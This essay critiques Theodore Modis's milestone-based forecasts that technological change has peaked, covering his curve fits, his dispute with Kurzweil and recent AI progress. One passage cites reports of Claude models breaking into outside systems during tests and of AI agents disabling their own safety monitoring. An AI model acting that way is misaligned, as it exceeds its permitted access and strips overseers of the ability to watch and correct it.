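Modis became interested in accelerating change in the mid-1990s. By his own account, he thought he was the first to have the idea of a coming singularity, then found that "a whole cult" already believed in it. He kept his distance because its members sounded unscientific to him. He recalls that the BBC science programme *Horizon* later considered his publications on the subject and found them "too speculative".

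### Twenty-eight milestones

Modis started with 20 turning points in history that he and some colleagues had brainstormed. An S-curve fitted them, but critics objected that the choice of events might be biased. So for his first journal article on the subject, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002), he collected thirteen lists containing 302 dates in all. The lists included the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer and one of his own. He sorted the dates into time buckets that get wider the further back they go, choosing the widths so that each bucket held one cluster. The peaks of these clusters are what he calls canonical milestones. The 28 milestones run from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates to 1995.

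To measure how much each milestone changed the world, he defined

importance = complexity × time to the next milestone

He reasoned that a milestone is more important if it adds more complexity, or if the world then stays the same for longer. He assumed that all 28 milestones are equally important, since each is among the greatest events of all time. The complexity a milestone adds is therefore a constant divided by the time until the next one. In his tables the constant is about 1 when time is in years. The transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA form one milestone at 1950, 45 years before the Internet, so together they add 1/45, or 0.022. The Industrial Revolution came 123 years before modern physics, so it adds only 0.008.

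This measure is odd because the complexity of the transistor depends entirely on what people invented afterwards. The latest milestone also has no complexity value until the next one arrives.

Modis plotted these values against the milestone's number, since on a calendar nearly all of them would pile up at the right-hand edge. He then fitted two curves, an exponential and a logistic life cycle, and turned their predictions back into dates. The 2002 paper counted from 2000 and put the next two logistic milestones at 2038 and 2083. His later papers count from 1995, which gives these dates:

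| Milestone | Logistic forecast | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

On the exponential curve, each gap is 2.1 times shorter than the one before. The first four are 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and the infinite series adds up to only about 25 years. Modis found this absurd and preferred the logistic curve, on which the rate of change peaked around 1990.

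The logistic curve also fitted better, with a chi-square of 20.2 against 28.3, which he quotes as 70 percent confidence against 30. Neither fit is bad, but a drop of 8 for one extra parameter would be fairly good evidence in a physics experiment, provided the error bars were real. But the curves can be distinguished only by the most recent milestones, and most of those had a single entry, so he "arbitrarily" gave them the average error of the others. Much of the case for a slowdown comes from the gap between the transistor and the next milestone, which is 45 years in his data and about 29 on the exponential curve. Counting the 1971 microprocessor as a milestone would split that gap into 24 and 21 years and give a much higher peak.

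A referee pointed Modis to another list, of 13 events, by Richard Coren. Modis fitted a curve to it and found that change peaked around 1860, which would mean it has been slowing ever since. He called the date "exceptionally good agreement" with 1990. A difference of 130 years is tiny compared with the age of the universe, but an estimate that imprecise is useless for predicting the next fifty years.

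### The review of Kurzweil's book

Kurzweil read the same milestones as evidence of continuing acceleration and plotted them in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *Technological Forecasting & Social Change* then asked Modis and four other members of its board to review the book. In his review, *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) accused Kurzweil of "para-science" and complained, among other things, that Kurzweil had trusted Modis's data too much.

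Modis listed the weaknesses himself. Two of the lists were not independent, because they relied heavily on the others. Boyer's had arrived without dates, so Modis had supplied them, and the other was his own guesswork. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had put on the Internet. Only Sagan's list had dates from the Big Bang to modern times. The others covered shorter periods, so different specialists' interests dominated different stretches of history. Kurzweil had checked none of this, and he had counted the average of thirteen lists as another list, which let him claim fifteen independent sources.

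These are fair complaints, but they weaken Modis's argument more than Kurzweil's. Of the twelve outside lists, only Sagan's treats the twentieth century separately, and it gives the whole century a single entry. The milestones of 1950 and 1995 come from Modis's own list. Modis needs them to argue for a slowdown, while Kurzweil could show a long acceleration without them.

Modis also admitted that he got fed up and stopped reading around page 150 of a 650-page book. He discusses a passage on S-curves from near the end, so he must have looked ahead, but he missed a lot of the argument he was reviewing.

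### How much growth is left at the "knee"?

Kurzweil wrote that many trends were approaching the "knee", the point where an exponential curve begins to look explosive. Modis objected that an exponential has no such point, because rescaling the vertical axis moves the apparent bend.

But he thought the idea could be used against Kurzweil. If every exponential is the start of an S-curve, one can ask how far above the knee the ceiling is. In his 2012 chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis takes 13 percent of the ceiling as the point at which nobody could still confuse an S-curve with an exponential, so a trend that still looks exponential should be below that. He also argues that nothing can seriously affect society before it reaches about 10 percent of its final size, much as a tree seedling can still be killed by rabbits. A trend that looks exponential and already matters must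 therefore be between 10 and 13 percent of its ceiling. *There Will Be No Singularity*, an abstract he wrote in 2011, concludes that any such trend can grow only seven to ten times more.

His limit on further growth changed considerably between 2006 and 2012. In 2006 he used three examples (world population, American oil and Moore's law) to place the knee between 3 and 28 percent of the ceiling. That allowed growth by a further factor of about 30, which he rounded up to 100. In 2012 he used the same examples to get 7 to 13 percent and a factor of at most 14. For oil, he simply moved the knee from 10 percent of the ceiling to 7, which is below his own minimum for affecting society. For Moore's law, he allowed three more generations of chips instead of five.

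Computing speed is a good test, since Kurzweil's case depends on it. The fastest supercomputer of late 2011 did about 10 quadrillion operations a second, and the fastest of late 2024 did 1.7 quintillion, roughly 165 times as many. That growth exceeds every version of the limit. The error is in the seedling argument. Whether something affects society depends on its current size, which may still be tiny compared with what it will become. Computers were already affecting society in 1995, and the fastest have since become about ten million times faster.

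The 2006 version already had a problem. Modis let Kurzweil's exponential run until 2045 before applying his factor of 100 to supercomputers. He concluded that computing speed would stop growing at around 10²⁵ operations a second, far short of the 10⁵⁰ Kurzweil expected eventually. Modis disagreed with Kurzweil about the distant future, but still allowed him all the computing power he wanted by 2045.

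### Kurzweil's reply

After Modis's chapter, the publisher printed replies by Kurzweil and by Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who had popularized the term "singularity".

Kurzweil was annoyed, with some reason. He had written in his book that each particular technology follows an S-curve. But when engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further, they moved to transistors and later to integrated circuits, and the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys kept growing exponentially. He accepts that physics sets a final limit, but he puts it trillions of times above the present level, so he expects the curve to level off too late to prevent a singularity. He also said that Modis had ignored about a hundred pages on software and that car accidents and AIDS have nothing to do with information technology.

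Modis had tried to answer the main point in advance. He argued that a series of S-curves forms a larger envelope curve, which also has a ceiling. He estimated how close that ceiling is from the length of the smaller curves, which in his model last longest around the middle of the envelope and get shorter towards both ends. If a dock worker loading computers notices that the product names change three times as often as they used to, then by his reckoning the underlying technology is about 87 percent exhausted.

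He applied this to Microsoft Windows, measuring each version's life by the time until the next release. Windows XP had lasted longest and its successors were lasting about half as long, so he expected Windows to stop growing by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then lasted more than six years, longer than XP, before Windows 11 appeared in 2021.

Modis is right that an envelope curve must eventually level off, and Kurzweil agrees. They disagree about when. To settle that, Modis would need to estimate the envelope's ceiling from its early part, which his own work on uncertainties had shown to be nearly impossible. Kurzweil has the stronger argument here, though the past changes of technology he points to don't prove there will always be another.

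Vinge asked how much computing power and software it takes to build superhuman intelligence. That is a better question, because a ceiling rules out a singularity only if it is below the required level. Modis never estimated that level.

### Would superhuman machines be dangerous?

Modis considered the possibility that he was wrong about computing power. In the same chapter he argued that superhuman machines would "certainly not pose a threat to humans by mid 21st century", and he was willing to say the same up to the year 2700.

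Modis gave several reasons to doubt that machines would overtake people. He argued that people would refuse to give machines the power to do so, or would build in safeguards. Machines would also need bodies to study humans as we study monkeys, but they couldn't build and maintain those bodies without the knowledge that the study was meant to provide. He added that quick thinking isn't all that matters, since the most intelligent people are seldom the richest or the most powerful.

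The last point is true of people, whose intelligence varies within a fairly narrow range. We can infer little from it about a machine far outside that range, and humans came to dominate other animals largely by thinking. The argument about bodies leaves out how much a machine can do through a network or by getting people to act for it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described how its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests, after a configuration error connected them to the Internet. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. These incidents are far from a takeover, but they show that Modis had very little basis for his assurance until 2700.

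### From missing milestones to AI

For about twenty years, the absence of new milestones was his best evidence. In his 2020 update of the 2002 paper, he pointed out that none of the milestones the exponential curve had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2022) counted five missing milestones and said there was no reason to revise his conclusion.

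The exponential curve had failed badly, since by 2022 it required a new milestone every few days. But Kurzweil had never forecast a singularity for the early 2020s, and a different curve fitted to much the same data gives a later date. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev re-analysed the version of the data in Kurzweil's book and got 2029.

The 2022 paper added a physical argument for a peak. When cream mixes into coffee, entropy (roughly, disorder) rises throughout, but complexity rises and then falls. The cup is simple to describe before and after the mixing, and complicated only while the cream is swirling. Modis proposed that complexity is the rate at which entropy grows, so if entropy follows an S-curve, complexity follows a bell curve. The comparison is attractive, but it doesn't show when human society will reach its peak. A cup of coffee also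 gets no energy from outside, whereas the Earth gets a constant supply from the sun.

He suggested that a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars, might form the 2033 milestone. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, written after ChatGPT became popular, Modis counted AI as a milestone by itself, dated it to 2023 and acknowledged that it had come ten years early.

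For this paper he limited the data to 14 milestones in human history, starting with the domestication of fire. He emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, two of whom suggested additions, and used a list from ChatGPT that he had checked and edited. The new fit again puts the peak at about the present and the next milestone between 2050 and 2052.

Modis says AI has reinforced his old conclusion, but AI fits his 2002 logistic curve less well than that suggests. The curve peaked at 0.0266, so milestones could never be less than about 38 years apart, but AI came 28 years after the previous milestone. That gap is still closer to the logistic forecast than to the exponential forecast of 13.4 years. With one milestone added, the new curve peaks higher and almost one milestone later, at about 28.8 instead of 27.9 in the old numbering.

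Something similar may have happened to Jin, Ni and colleagues. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025), they cite Modis and fit several S-curves to the number of well-known AI systems. Their data end in 2023, and they found that the present wave of AI was growing fastest around 2024. They expect it to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. However, the number of systems is a poor measure of what the best ones can do.

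AI has advanced since then. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof the next month in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

Forecasters have also been bringing their dates forward. The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance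 that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

If that happened in 2028 and counted as a new milestone, the gap after 2023 would be five years. The complexity of the 2023 milestone would then be 0.2, nearly six times the value on Modis's curve. More cautious forecasts don't fit his curve either. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. That is ten years before Modis expects anything comparable to the Internet.

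Modis could reply that all this belongs to the 2023 milestone. His method has no rule against it, and he has already put social media and "big data" in that milestone, although both were well established by about 2010. Someone defending the exponential could just as well date those two to 2009, the year a milestone was due on that curve.

Modis (2026) is more careful in his most recent paper, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*. He still places AI at the end of the maximum and expects a smaller cluster of innovations around 2050, but he now calls the milestones a "heuristic indicator" and says it is an open question whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

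### Do recent events only look more important?

Modis himself raised the best objection to the whole exercise at the end of his 2012 chapter. Someone had told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. People know more about recent events and forget old ones, and he wrote that this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern". In that case there may have been no acceleration at all. By his account, the book's editor objected vehemently to the passage and he had to insist on keeping it.

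In the 2025 paper he answered that the greatest milestones are unlikely to be forgotten, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten any. This addresses forgetting, but people can also overrate recent events, and the most recent milestones determine where his curve peaks.

In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev considered a version of the same worry based on the Weber–Fechner law, which says that people perceive differences relative to the size of what they are comparing. Ten years therefore seems a long time between recent inventions but very short in the Bronze Age. He found that this effect could produce a curve of the right shape, but concluded that most of the acceleration is real. That is plausible for the last few centuries, when population, energy use and scientific output all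 accelerated, since measuring them doesn't require choosing milestones.

It is less convincing for the series as a whole, because of the way Modis sorted his dates. If each time bucket is about twice as wide as the next, each milestone will be roughly half as far back as the one before, almost regardless of what happened. From the Big Bang to the milestone of 1900, the distance to the year 2000 shrinks by an average factor of 2.1 from one date to the next. The gaps in his exponential fit shrink by the same factor.
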